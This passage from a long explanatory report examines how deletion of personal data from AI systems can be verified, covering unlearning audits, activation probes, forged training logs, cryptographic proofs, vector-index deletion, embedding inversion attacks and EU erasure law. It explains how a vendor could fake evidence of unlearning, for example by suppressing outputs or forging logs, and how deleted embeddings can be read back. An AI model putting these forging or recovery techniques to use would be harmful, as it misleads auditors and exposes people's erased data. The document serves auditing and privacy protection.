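The customer with the toaster cannot run any of these tests, so she depends on evidence from others. Also in November 2026, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, examined whether unlearning methods let a vendor produce such evidence. They applied eleven methods to TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and scored them on four criteria:

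- forgetting: the model no longer gives the forgotten answers;
- retention: it still gives the others;
- leakage: someone who sees only its answers cannot tell which subjects it has unlearned; and
- auditability: the vendor can show a measurable difference between forgotten and retained data.

None of the eleven methods met all four criteria. Direct preference optimisation, which here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" on forgotten questions, failed only on leakage. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) and two others failed only on retention. Leakage matters because an unusual answer can reveal a deletion. If a shop's assistant discusses every past customer except one, a curious person can guess that the missing customer asked to be erased.

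The audit statistic is the average drop in log-probability per token of an answer:

G = average of (ln P under the original model − ln P under the unlearned model)

If the probability of each token in a forgotten reply falls from 0.5 to 0.05, G is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the probability of each token in a retained reply falls from 0.5 to 0.45, G is about 0.1. The vendor calculates G for both kinds of data and reports how well G separates the two.

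Three of the eleven methods often produced too small a difference, so Tiwary and colleagues added a training stage that creates one. It penalises the model until G reaches 6 on the forget set, which makes a typical token about 400 times less probable, and holds G near zero on retained data. Because this makes the deletion more noticeable from outside, they also changed how the service writes its replies:

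1. The original model, which trained on the user's data, drafts a reply.
2. The system calculates G for the draft using both models.
3. If G is below a threshold, the service sends the draft.
4. Otherwise, the original model tries again without the main words of the rejected draft, up to three times.
5. If every draft fails, the service sends the one with the lowest G.

With the largest model and forget set, the average retention score across the eleven methods rose from 0.63 to 0.96. The average leakage score (higher is better) rose from 0.75 to 0.99. The gain in retention is expected because the original model now generates the answers. On news articles, where forgotten and retained texts overlap more, average retention fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

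This system suppresses the data instead of removing it. The vendor must keep running the original weights, and the unlearned model only screens their output. The toaster customer would receive a convincing G for her chat while the model trained on that chat kept answering questions.

The evidence is also hard for her to challenge because the vendor holds both models and computes the statistic. The extra training stage shows that the vendor can produce a large G on demand. Tiwary and colleagues tried four statistics and reported the best one for each method. For one method, three of them separated forgotten from retained data perfectly, while the fourth ranked every pair the wrong way round. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, warns that providers may show only favourable results. It cites research in which a model passed one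 criterion for unlearning and failed another. An outside auditor should therefore choose the statistic before the vendor computes anything.

### What remains inside the model

Both November audits rely on the probabilities or text that a model produces. An auditor with internal access can also examine activations. Goel and colleagues trained probes to predict from activations whether a text belonged to the forget set. They estimated, in bits, how much of this information the original and unlearned models share. One bit is enough to fully answer a yes-or-no question.

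In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tested on TOFU, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent and 0.08 after representation misdirection (RMU). A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002, so the measure falls almost to zero when the data was never there. The estimates are lower bounds, so a high value is good evidence of incomplete removal, but a low value is only weak evidence that removal succeeded.

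The exact figures may be unreliable. The information erased and the information left should add up to what the original model held, so the total should be the same for every method, but the published figures add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU. However, the ranking was the same in all three model families, and models with more residual information were also more vulnerable to known attacks that restore forgotten material.

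Another study found a similar result. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers for 400 fictitious people, then applied five unlearning methods. One of the resulting models usually wrote nonsense when asked for a postcode, yet an auditor with internal access could still recover nearly all of the postcodes the model had supposedly forgotten. These details can't be inferred from other people's records, so generalisation does not explain the result.

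*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) partly explains why unlearning is easily reversed. Unlearning mainly changes the strongest patterns in a model's activations and leaves weaker ones almost untouched. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods in general suppress outputs while the underlying knowledge stays in the activations. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), which audited published models produced by eight unlearning methods, notes that the standard benchmarks certify unlearning from outputs alone and so cannot detect this remaining knowledge.

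Researchers disagree about which methods work best, partly because they measure different things:

| Method | Bits left in Llama 8B (Goel and colleagues) | Criteria met on TOFU (Tiwary and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | None in full |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.32 | Forgetting, auditability |
| NPO | 0.26 | Forgetting, leakage, auditability |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | Auditability; forgetting and leakage in part |
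| RMU | 0.08 | Forgetting, auditability |

Plain gradient ascent does badly on both measures. RMU leaves the least information by Goel and colleagues' measure, but it fails Tiwary and colleagues' leakage criterion because its answers on forgotten subjects look abnormal. The probes may also overstate how much information RMU removes, because they read activations, which RMU scrambles by design.

Model size also changes the ranking. When Tiwary and colleagues made models forget a tenth of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, RMU's retention score was 0.30 on a model with 1 billion weights and 0.99 on one with 8 billion. The shop should therefore ask for results on the model it uses, and should not accept a vendor's claim to have used a "leading method" as evidence.

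### Why weights alone cannot prove deletion

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that training with or without a given record can produce the same weights. Even an auditor with every weight and unlimited time may therefore be unable to tell from the weights alone whether the record was used.

Each training step moves every weight according to the average slope over a small batch of examples. Suppose one batch contained the toaster chat, with a slope of 3 for a certain weight, and a parcel chat with a slope of 1, for an average of 2. Two other chats with slopes of 1.5 and 2.5 also average 2, so they would have moved this weight by the same amount. A real substitute batch has to match on millions of weights at once and will do so only approximately. But an auditor who repeats a training step must tolerate small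 errors, because different machines round differently.

Suppose the vendor keeps a training log that lists the saved weights at each step and the batch that produced the next ones. An auditor checks it by repeating some steps and comparing the results. A dishonest vendor could replace every batch that contained the toaster chat with a substitute that has nearly the same effect. The log would then describe a plausible training run without her chat that ends in the weights the vendor already has, so it would appear to prove exact retraining even though the vendor had changed nothing. Researchers call this forging, and Thudi and colleagues showed that it was possible with standard models and datasets.

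Some definitions of unlearning require only that the final weights be close to those of a retrained model. The unchanged weights may already meet that standard, which undermines these definitions. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that an auditor can verify only that the vendor ran a particular algorithm. The same limit holds for methods with a mathematical guarantee, since the guarantee doesn't apply if the vendor ran something else.

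Tests on weights are still useful despite this argument, because they can expose a failed deletion even though passing them cannot prove a successful one. If the assistant recites the toaster customer's order number, the deletion failed, whatever the log shows. It is also unsettled how easily a vendor could forge a long log in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that such attacks appear to threaten any attempt to establish what a model trained on. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) identifies the expense of retraining as a motive for forging, but its mathematical analysis suggests that auditors may be able to defend against it.

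### Testing the procedure

If deletion is a property of the procedure, an auditor can test the procedure by running it many times. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) do this in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* to check claims about ε, which limits how far unlearned models may differ from retrained ones.

In a simplified version, the auditor takes two groups of chats, A and B, and tosses a coin. The winning group goes into the training data and the vendor's procedure then removes it, while the other group is never used. The auditor examines the final model and guesses which group it was. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be right half the time. If the procedure satisfies a given ε (with δ = 0), they can be right at most

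e^(2ε) ÷ (1 + e^(2ε))

of the time. The factor of 2 arises because the model that unlearned A and the model that unlearned B may each differ from the retrained model by up to ε. An auditor who is right 90% of the time over many repetitions can therefore conclude that ε is at least ½ × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.1. If the vendor had promised ε = 0.1, that promise would be false.

In the full audit, the auditor guesses about many groups at once, which allows much higher bounds. Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied it to image classifiers and to models trained on Shakespeare's text. Two methods with mathematical guarantees had very small lower bounds, consistent with their claims. Methods without guarantees, including gradient ascent and further training on the retain set, often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. A limit of ε = 50 guarantees practically nothing, because it allows probabilities to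 differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

A low bound does not confirm the vendor's claim, because a more skilled auditor might guess more accurately. The audit also requires repeated training and unlearning, which is feasible for a small adapter but not for a large base model. Finally, the audit does not show that the vendor used the tested procedure on the shop's 50 chats.

### Logs, proofs and trusted third parties

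A tamper-evident log can help to close that gap. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, record every update to a model in a hash chain. The hash of each entry covers both the entry and the previous hash:

hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)

If the vendor later alters a log entry, that entry's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who saved the latest hash can detect the change without seeing the data or the weights. In tests with adapters on Llama models, logging added 3.4 milliseconds (5.7%) to each training step, and checking the log took less than a second.

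The chain proves that nobody has rewritten the history since someone outside the company saved a hash, but the history could already have been false when the vendor wrote it. If a vendor records "removed 50 chats" without removing them, the chain will still be valid. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the vendor follows the protocol.

Cryptographic proofs require less trust in the vendor. With a zero-knowledge proof, the vendor can convince an auditor that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The vendor might publish a hash of the shop's 10,000 chats before training, and later prove that the new weights result from training steps that used only the 9,950 chats not marked for removal. To prevent forging, the proof must also restrict how the vendor chooses its batches, because the arithmetic in a forged step is correct too. *zkUnlearner* (2025)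 proposes such proofs for unlearning, with defences against two published ways of forging.

The main obstacle is the computation required. According to Li and colleagues, proofs of training take a lot of computation to produce and work only for fairly small models. Even a valid proof covers only what the vendor included in it. It would not reveal a near-copy of the toaster chat among the other 9,950 chats, or a backup of the old weights on another machine. The customer would also need to know that the vendor is using the weights covered by the proof to answer questions, which hardware attestation could show.

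A trusted third party can hold secrets that neither side should see. In *TrustErase*, by Hendrix, Russo and colleagues (2026), each set of things to forget has its own secret table of numbers, C, called a passport, which sits between an adapter's two tables, B and A. The vendor releases only altered tables in which C is hidden. An authority that holds the original B and A can recover C and check that it matches the passport for the promised deletion. With single numbers instead of tables, if B is 2, A is 5 and the released product is 30, C must be 30 ÷ (2 × 5) = 3.

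Deletion is fast because the vendor only has to switch passports, but it works best for deletions the vendor anticipated during training. The check shows that the vendor installed the right passport, but not whether the passport makes the model forget. Since the base model stays in place and all the passports share B and A, the result is closer to suppression than removal. Hendrix and colleagues tested the method only on small image classifiers. Everyone also has to trust the authority, which could leak the passports or approve a false claim.

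### Records planted by the customer

The shop can also collect its own evidence if it prepares before the first upload. It could add 20 invented chats to its training data, each giving a random four-digit code for a fictitious product. After the vendor reports deleting these chats, the shop switches retrieval off and asks the model for each code once. A model that never saw the codes would have a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of guessing each one, so the chance of at least one correct answer is about 0.2%. A correct code would be strong evidence that the chats still influence the weights, provided the shop has ruled out stored memory and other copies.

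Wrong answers would be much weaker evidence, since the model may never have memorised the codes, so the shop should also ask for them before the deletion. The vendor could also cheat by removing only the planted chats, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can defeat this kind of check. The planted chats should therefore look like ordinary ones, and the shop should include them unmarked in a larger deletion request.

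### Who can check what

In the table below, "user" means the shopper with the toaster, who has an ordinary account, and "customer" means the shop. We assume the regulator has internal access and the vendor's cooperation.

| Check | User | Customer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant still repeat the record? | Yes, for her own chat | Yes | Yes |
| Membership inference | No | Only if the vendor returns log-probabilities for text that the shop supplies | Yes, with a retrained model to validate the test |
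| Planted records | No | Yes, if the shop planted them before training | Yes, in a test run |
| Comparison of the model before and after | No | Only if the vendor keeps the old version available | Yes |
| Information left in the activations | No | No | Yes |
| Repeated runs of the unlearning procedure | No | Only for its own fine-tuning, if the vendor offers both training and unlearning | Yes, for small models or adapters |
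| Hash-chained log | Only that nobody has altered it since she saved a hash | The same | Also whether the entries match the vendor's own records |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, if the vendor publishes one and she has the software | Yes, and the shop can check that it covers the right chats | Yes |
| Backups and other copies of the old weights | No | No | Only those that an inspection finds |

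## Deleting entries from an embedding index

The 50 bad chats are also in the shop's embedding index. Each has its own entries, so the shop can specify exactly which ones it wants removed. How the index works largely determines whether the vendor then erases those entries or only hides them.

### How an HNSW index finds an entry

Comparing a question with every stored embedding takes too long when there are millions of them. Many large indexes therefore search a graph, in which each entry keeps a short list of links to nearby entries. Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*, introduced the best-known design, usually shortened to HNSW. The bottom layer of the graph contains every entry. Each higher layer contains a random selection from the layer below, with longer links that let a search cross the index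 quickly. The highest layer for a new entry is

−ln(U) × m, rounded down

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. With m = 1/ln 16, one entry in 16 reaches each further layer, so 10,000 entries would put about 625 in the second layer and 39 in the third.

Suppose the index holds six chats, each embedding is a single number, and each entry can keep at most two links. A seventh chat, which explains the 30-day limit, then arrives at position 10.

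| Position | Chat | Links before | Links after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parcel is late | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Parcel is lost | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | Parcel arrives damaged | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| 6 | Staff refund a toaster on day 75 | 3, 9 | 3, 9 |
| 9 | Staff refund a faulty lamp | 6, 11 | 6, 10 |
| 10 | Staff explain that refunds end after 30 days | – | 9, 11 |
| 11 | Staff refuse a refund on day 40 | 9 | 9, 10 |

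The upper layer contains only entries 1 and 6, linked to each other, and every search starts at 1. The index inserts the new chat as follows:

1. It draws a random number, which here places the chat in the bottom layer only.
2. It searches for the chat's nearest neighbours and finds 9 and 11.
3. It links the new chat to both, and both back to the new chat.
4. Entry 9 now has three links, one too many. Starting with the nearest, the index keeps a link only if its target is closer to 9 than to every target already kept. It keeps 10, drops 11 (which is closer to 10 than to 9) and keeps 6.

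Entry 11 still links to 9, although 9 no longer links to 11.

A customer asks about returning a kettle, and the embedding of the question is 10.2. The search starts at 1 and moves to 6, which is closer. It drops to the bottom layer and moves to 9 and then to 10. Neither entry linked to 10 is closer, so the search returns 10, the chat about the 30-day limit. Real searches keep a list of several promising entries, so one poor step rarely ruins the result.

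### Why deleting one entry can hide others

Suppose the shop deletes the toaster chat, a bad precedent, and the index drops entry 6 and every link to it. The same search now starts at 1, moves through 2 to 3 and stops, because 3 has no link to anything closer. The assistant receives a chat about a damaged parcel. Entries 9, 10 and 11, which include the chat that states the correct rule, are still in the index, but no path leads to them.

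Sengupta gives a similar example in *Robust HNSW Vector Retrieval under Dynamic Product Updates via Local Rewiring* and warns that such losses build up without any error message. Real entries have more links than the ones in these examples, so a complete break is less likely.

The index could repair the damage by linking 3 to 9, but finding every entry that needs repair is harder. If the shop instead deleted the lamp chat at 9, that entry's list of links would lead the index to 6 and 10 but not to 11, which also links to 9. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *MERIT* that graph indexes store only outgoing links to save space. Storing incoming links too would double the space used for links and slow down every update, while searching for them makes deletion slow. On a standard collection, three existing methods took between 2 and 14 times as long to delete an entry as to insert one.

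Wu and colleagues' own method runs a limited search for entries that link to the deleted one and reconnects those it finds. It also changes the deleted entry's version number, so any link the search missed stops working. Deletion then takes about as much work as insertion.

### Soft deletion, removal and rebuilding

Soft deletion avoids the repair problem by marking an entry as deleted and leaving it in the graph. Searches can still pass through the entry but don't return it. In *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025) compared soft deletion with removing the entry and all its links, and with rebuilding the whole graph from the remaining entries. They kept an HNSW index at 500,000 entries and repeatedly replaced up to 100,000 of them.

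| | Soft deletion | Removal | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to delete 100,000 entries | About 0.0001 seconds | Up to about 100 seconds | About 100 seconds or more |
| Search accuracy after repeated updates | Keeps falling | Falls, then levels off | Highest |
| Search speed | Slowest | Fastest | In between |
| Memory used | Grows with every update | Constant | Constant |

The deletions in this experiment included no repair of the lost links, although later insertions restored some of them. Methods that repair links can do better. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one such method still found 99.8% of the true ten nearest neighbours after half the entries were deleted, and another found 98.8%.

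The poor accuracy of soft deletion depends partly on the test. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes an experiment that deleted 80% of the entries and added none. Soft deletion gave more accurate results than periodic rebuilding, but searches were slower and it used more memory. Searches can still pass through entries marked as deleted, so no path breaks. Yamashita and colleagues' version, however, collects the nearest entries first and then removes the deleted ones, which can leave few results or none.

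Rebuilding takes about the same time whether 1,000 entries were deleted or 100,000, so operators of large indexes tend to process deletions in batches. The shop doesn't need to wait, because rebuilding an index of 10,000 chats would take a few seconds at the speeds Yamashita and colleagues measured.

Yamashita and colleagues measured memory but not disk space. A program can drop an entry from memory while an old index file remains on disk. Even deleting that file usually leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them.

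Hosted services tend to combine soft deletion with a later clean-up. Pinecone, which sells hosted embedding indexes, tells customers that it marks data for deletion and keeps it, inaccessible to any user, for up to 90 days before permanently deleting it. Weaviate, whose software customers can also run themselves, documents a periodic clean-up of deletion markers that may take longer as the index grows.

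### Why an embedding can reveal its text

A soft-deleted embedding still matters because it preserves much of the text's meaning, which search requires. It also has ample room for detail. An embedding of 768 32-bit numbers occupies 24,576 bits, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 need only about 500 bits (32 × log₂ 50,000).

Anyone with access to the embedding model can guess a text, embed the guess and compare the result with the target, even though nobody can run the model backwards directly. Suppose "A customer returns something" has a similarity of 0.80 to the deleted embedding, "Staff refund an appliance" 0.91 and "Staff refund a toaster after 75 days" 0.98. The guesses are getting closer to the content of the chat, which the guesser has never seen.

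Vec2Text, a published inversion model, automates this process. It learns from many pairs of texts and embeddings how to revise a guess based on the remaining difference. It works best on text that resembles its training data. An order number or an unusual surname may barely affect the embedding, so the model can recover the subject of a text but get such details wrong.

### The "Ghost Vectors" experiments

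In *Ghost Vectors* (June 2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues tested whether deleted embeddings remain readable. They loaded 5,000 short Wikipedia extracts into each of three systems and deleted 500 of them.

- In ChromaDB, ordinary requests no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers read all 500 embeddings from the index file. Each had a similarity above 0.999 to the original.
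- The type of FAISS index they tested has no delete function. An application has to hide unwanted entries itself, so it is no surprise that all 500 embeddings were still there.
- They could not read Weaviate's storage format. They inferred that the embeddings remained because disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion.

The evidence on Weaviate is weak because it relies on disk use, which can grow as a system records deletions and shrink later. In *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, a thread on Weaviate's forum, a user posted a log showing that the software had cleaned up 162,375 deletion markers, yet disk use had not fallen. The unchanged disk use does not show whether any particular embedding survived.

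Chakraborttii and colleagues then applied Vec2Text to deleted embeddings. It recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places from 98 biographies of living people. The reconstructions were far from complete. Those of the Wikipedia extracts scored 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. When the researchers added overwhelming random noise to the embeddings, Vec2Text's output still scored about 0.073, because any two fluent English texts share some words.

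Some of the recovered names and places could have come from similar records that were still live. The researchers therefore examined the 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the index, and recovered identifying information from nine of them.

Vec2Text's results on medical text varied greatly. It recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28% of diagnoses from 1,000 invented patient records, but no dates of birth or record numbers. On 100 real intensive-care notes it almost completely failed, with overlap scores between 0.005 and 0.009. Further training on medical text and a different way of choosing words raised the score to 0.232 on the records retained for that test. Attackers could do better with a specialised model, but these results don't show how much they would recover from a typical hospital's index.

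The shop would also want to know whether the attack works on its vendor's embeddings. The score was only 0.020 on embeddings from OpenAI, a result that Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the models. They also report that the attack transfers to other embedding models, but they used those models only to judge texts already reconstructed from the original model's embeddings. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well Vec2Text inverts embeddings from another model.

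With photographs, the researchers identified the person in 99% of cases without inverting the deleted face embeddings, by comparing them with live embeddings of the same people.

All of these attacks assume that someone can read the raw storage, such as a dishonest employee or a thief with a backup. An ordinary customer cannot do this through the vendor's interface. Pinecone also encrypts stored data, which protects against the theft of a disk but not against an insider who can use the key. Chakraborttii and colleagues also assume that the attacker obtains the embeddings but not the original text. However, an assistant that retrieves documents needs the text as well, and if that text has also survived where the attacker can read it, there is no need to reconstruct it.

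### What the European guidance requires

Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that soft deletion may breach the right to erasure in EU data protection law. They cite "Guidelines 05/2019 on the right to erasure" from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities. They say the guidelines require erasure to be verifiable and irreversible and to extend to backups.

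This is a misreading, and the title is wrong too. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) cover only requests to remove links from a search engine's results for a person's name. They set no such standard for erasure and do not discuss backups. Under the guidelines, the personal data normally stays in the search engine's index, where people can still find it using other search terms, which is closer to soft deletion than to erasure.

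The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), based on replies from 764 organisations, accepts that altering a backup is not always advisable, since an organisation may need an intact copy after a cyberattack. In that case, the report recommends keeping track of erasure requests and reapplying them to any restored system. It also recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. These recommendations are not binding. Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about how organisations delete data from backups.

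### Destroying an encryption key

An operator can also make data unreadable by encrypting it and destroying the key. Suppose the stored digit is 6 and the secret key is 7. The operator adds them and keeps only the last digit of the sum, 3. Once the key is gone, the 3 could stand for any digit. But anyone who still has a copy of the key can recover the 6. Real encryption is much more complex but depends on the key in the same way.

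If the operator encrypts each person's data with a separate key from the start, destroying one key makes that person's data unreadable in every encrypted copy, including backups. However, the index has to compare unencrypted embeddings when it searches, so readable copies may exist in memory or temporary files.

Chakraborttii and colleagues' version encrypts the embeddings when someone asks for deletion and then discards the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records, and afterwards Vec2Text recovered nothing. But copies made before the encryption, including backups, remain readable. The encrypted entries also stay in the graph. In one test, the share of correct search results fell to 90.4%, so the operator still has to remove the entries and repair their links.

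Someone also has to delete the key itself. The researchers found that SQLite, a widely used database program, can leave a deleted key in unused parts of its file. Other copies may be in memory, in a backup of the key store or with an administrator. Special hardware that never releases the key reduces this risk. The method also produces a signed record of each deletion, but the organisation that deletes the data signs it, and a valid signature does not prove that no other copy of the key exists.

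Pinecone lets customers encrypt their data with keys they manage through a cloud provider. The shop could use such a key to cut off access to its data when it leaves the vendor. But if one key covers the whole index, destroying that key to erase the toaster customer's chat would erase the other 9,999 chats too.

### Where a deleted chat can survive

Even perfect removal from the graph deals with only one copy. The toaster chat could survive in all of these places:

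| Copy | In the shop's case | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | The file uploaded to the vendor, and the original in the shop's support software | Delete each separately |
| Text chunks | The chat's text, split into pieces for retrieval | Delete every piece |
| Embeddings | One entry in the graph for each piece | Remove them and repair the graph, or rebuild it |
| Cache | A saved answer that mentions the toaster refund | Clear the cache or let it expire |
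| Backups | Last week's copy of the index | Delete them, let them expire, or repeat the deletion after a restore |
| Summaries | A note that staff often give regular customers late refunds | Find and rewrite or delete each one |
| Logs and audit files | Past prompts that included the chat | Delete them or remove the personal details |
| Trained models | The assistant's fine-tuned weights | Retrain without the chat |

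Summaries are easy to miss during deletion because each has its own text, embedding and identifier. If an automated system wrote a note about a shop's regular customers from 20 chats, deleting those chats would leave the note in place, and the shop's assistant could still retrieve it. The shop should therefore record which chats went into each summary.

Pinecone recommends using the same prefix in the identifiers of all pieces of a document. If the pieces of the toaster chat were "chat4711#1", "chat4711#2" and "chat4711#3", the shop could list every identifier that starts with "chat4711#" and delete those pieces. This works only if the shop chose such identifiers when it uploaded the chats.

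Restoring a backup can bring back deleted entries. Pinecone describes a backup as a static copy from which a customer can create a new index. If the shop deletes the toaster chat in June and then restores a backup from May, the restored index will contain the chat. The shop should keep a list of deleted identifiers, without the chats themselves, and delete those entries again before using the restored index.

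### What separate storage solves

Pinecone also recommends a separate partition, called a namespace, for each customer or user. The shop could erase everything in the toaster customer's namespace with one command, without searching for her chats among thousands of others. Separate storage prevents the assistant from showing her details to somebody else, provided the software selects the right namespace for each question.

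However, the shop built its index so that the assistant could learn from similar past cases. With one namespace per shopper, a question about a kettle would no longer retrieve the toaster chat, but it would also miss other customers' useful chats about kettles. The 50 bad chats may also belong to 50 different people, so deleting whole namespaces would remove their harmless chats too. For this problem, a label on each chat, such as "late refund", would be more useful than separate storage.

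Deleting a namespace doesn't delete copies of the data outside it. Pinecone tells developers that once they delete a person's data from the index, the language model can no longer answer questions about that person. This is true only if the model has no other source of the information. The shop's assistant was fine-tuned on the same chats, so it may still be able to answer questions about the toaster refund even when the index is empty.

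### Deleting the refund chats

The shop can start by searching the index with the text of each of the 50 chats it has already identified. This should also find summaries and complaints that describe the same refunds. A person should read the matches before the shop deletes anything, because a chat in which staff refuse a late refund may be almost as similar to the search text as one in which they grant it.

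After the deletion, the shop can look up each identifier and repeat the searches. If a deleted chat still appears, the deletion has failed. If none appears, the assistant can no longer retrieve the chats in these ways, though the vendor may still hold them on disk.

The shop should also check that the deletion has not hidden other entries. It can take 100 ordinary questions, compare each with all the remaining embeddings to find the nearest chats, and see whether the index returns the same ones. With 9,950 embeddings of 1,000 numbers each, this takes about 10 million multiplications per question, which is little work for a laptop. The shop needs its own copy of the embeddings, or new ones from the same embedding model, because embeddings from different models are not comparable.

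Finally, it can repeat the 300 refund questions. The earlier comparison suggests that the rate of late refund promises would fall from 8% to about 3%, and that the remaining ones would come from the tuned model. If the rate stays at 8%, the shop can look at the text the assistant retrieved for each bad answer and find the entry the shop missed.

Unlike the weights, the index lets the shop list what is stored, delete one chat without affecting the rest, and restore it if the deletion was a mistake. The shop still has to rely on the vendor's promise, or on an inspection by someone with access to the vendor's disks, to know that the copies there are deleted.

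## Laws and orders that require correction or deletion

Suppose the toaster customer asks the shop to erase everything it holds about her. The shop can remove her chat from the index, and it may be able to order a new model tuned without it. Data protection law determines whether it must. Copyright law, consumer protection law and the EU's AI Act can also lead to orders against a model, but usually a rights holder requests these orders or an authority initiates them.

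### The rights to rectification and erasure

Under Article 16 of the GDPR, a person can require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them. Article 17 lets them require erasure, but only on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It may refuse erasure if, among other things, another law obliges it to keep the data. A shop may therefore keep a record of a customer's refund for its accounts, but bookkeeping rules do not require it to keep the customer's chat about the refund in an assistant's training data.

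The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The chat in the index qualifies, and so does any answer that names the customer. But the assistant's tendency to promise late refunds isn't information about anybody, so the shop can't use the GDPR to make the vendor remove it.

Her request should go to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The shop is the controller for the chats, with the vendor usually acting on its instructions, while the vendor is the controller for the base model's training data. The vendor still has duties over the chats even if it doesn't know who the customer is. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft by Europe's data protection authorities, gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. In that example, the records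 count as personal data for the agency too if the retailer can identify the customers.

### The dispute over weights

In July 2024, the data protection authority of Hamburg, a German city-state, argued in HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a model's weights contain no personal data, which would leave the customer with no right to have anything erased from tuned weights. The authority reasons that a typical model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone, and that training records only how such fragments tend to follow one another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers as personal data, but each of these points to a particular person or object, and the authority finds no such pointer in a model's weights. Denmark's authority had reached the same conclusion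 in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

The Hamburg authority knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models. It argued that EU case law counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort, and that these attacks may fail on both points. One research team had put the cost of an attack at $200, but the authority objected that this figure covered only the 25 million queries and left out the expertise, the labour and the comparison with nine terabytes of training text.

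The argument from tokens would also exclude ordinary text files from personal data. A text file consists of numbers that stand for single letters, yet a file containing "Mia Müller has lied" is personal data because a program can put the sentence back together. The argument from effort is stronger, but the effort required depends on who is looking. The toaster customer, for example, has her own copy of the chat and would recognise it at once if the assistant repeated it.

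Ireland's authority asked the EDPB for a common position, and the answer, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), followed that December. The EDPB considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Two things must both be very unlikely for every person in the training data:

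- that someone extracts her data directly from the model; and
- that someone obtains it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

The anonymity assessment covers all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people not meant to have the model. It must also consider direct access to the weights, so an output filter alone cannot make a model anonymous. Some models automatically fail the assessment, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to imitate her voice.

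The two positions lead to different results for the toaster customer and for businesses that use a vendor's model:

| Question | HmbBfDI | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Can the weights contain her data? | No | Yes, depending on the model |
| What can she have corrected or erased? | Inputs and outputs | Also data in the weights, if the model is not anonymous and a ground for erasure applies |
| The vendor trained the model unlawfully. May a customer still use it? | Yes, the violation concerns only the vendor | Yes if the model is anonymous; otherwise it depends partly on whether the customer made proper checks |

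The EDPB expects more thorough checks where the risks are higher. A business could hardly claim not to know that a vendor had broken the law if a court or authority had already found so. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), has also moved away from the Hamburg view. When it opened a consultation on AI models in July 2025, it stated that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

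### Comparing models with and without a person's record

The draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026 add a way to settle doubtful cases. Data is not anonymous if someone can use it to infer something about an identifiable person, as long as the inference could affect that person's rights or interests and does not follow from general knowledge. Ideally, an investigator traces how the inference arises. Where a system is too opaque for that, the EDPB suggests making the same inference with and without that person's records in the data.

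Suppose the vendor trains one model on all 10,000 chats and another without the toaster customer's chat, and a tester asks each model 100 times on which day the shop refunded her toaster. If the first answers "day 75" 40 times and the second only once, the answer relies on her record. If both give it 40 times, they infer it from other chats. Researchers define exact unlearning by almost the same comparison, but they compare everything the models might do, while the EDPB compares one inference about one person. Like exact unlearning, the test is practical for an adapter but usually not for a base model.

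The inference also has to be reliable enough to act on. In one of the EDPB's examples, an analyst estimates the salaries of all employees in an organisation and gets one right but cannot tell which, so the inference does not count. Similarly, if the assistant's answers varied and only two in 100 said "day 75", nobody could tell that this was the true one. However, a technique that works reliably against a single person is enough, and the EDPB treats a dataset that mixes personal and non-personal data as personal data unless its holder handles the parts separately. Model weights are hard to separate in this way, so one extractable chat could bring the whole tuned model under the GDPR.

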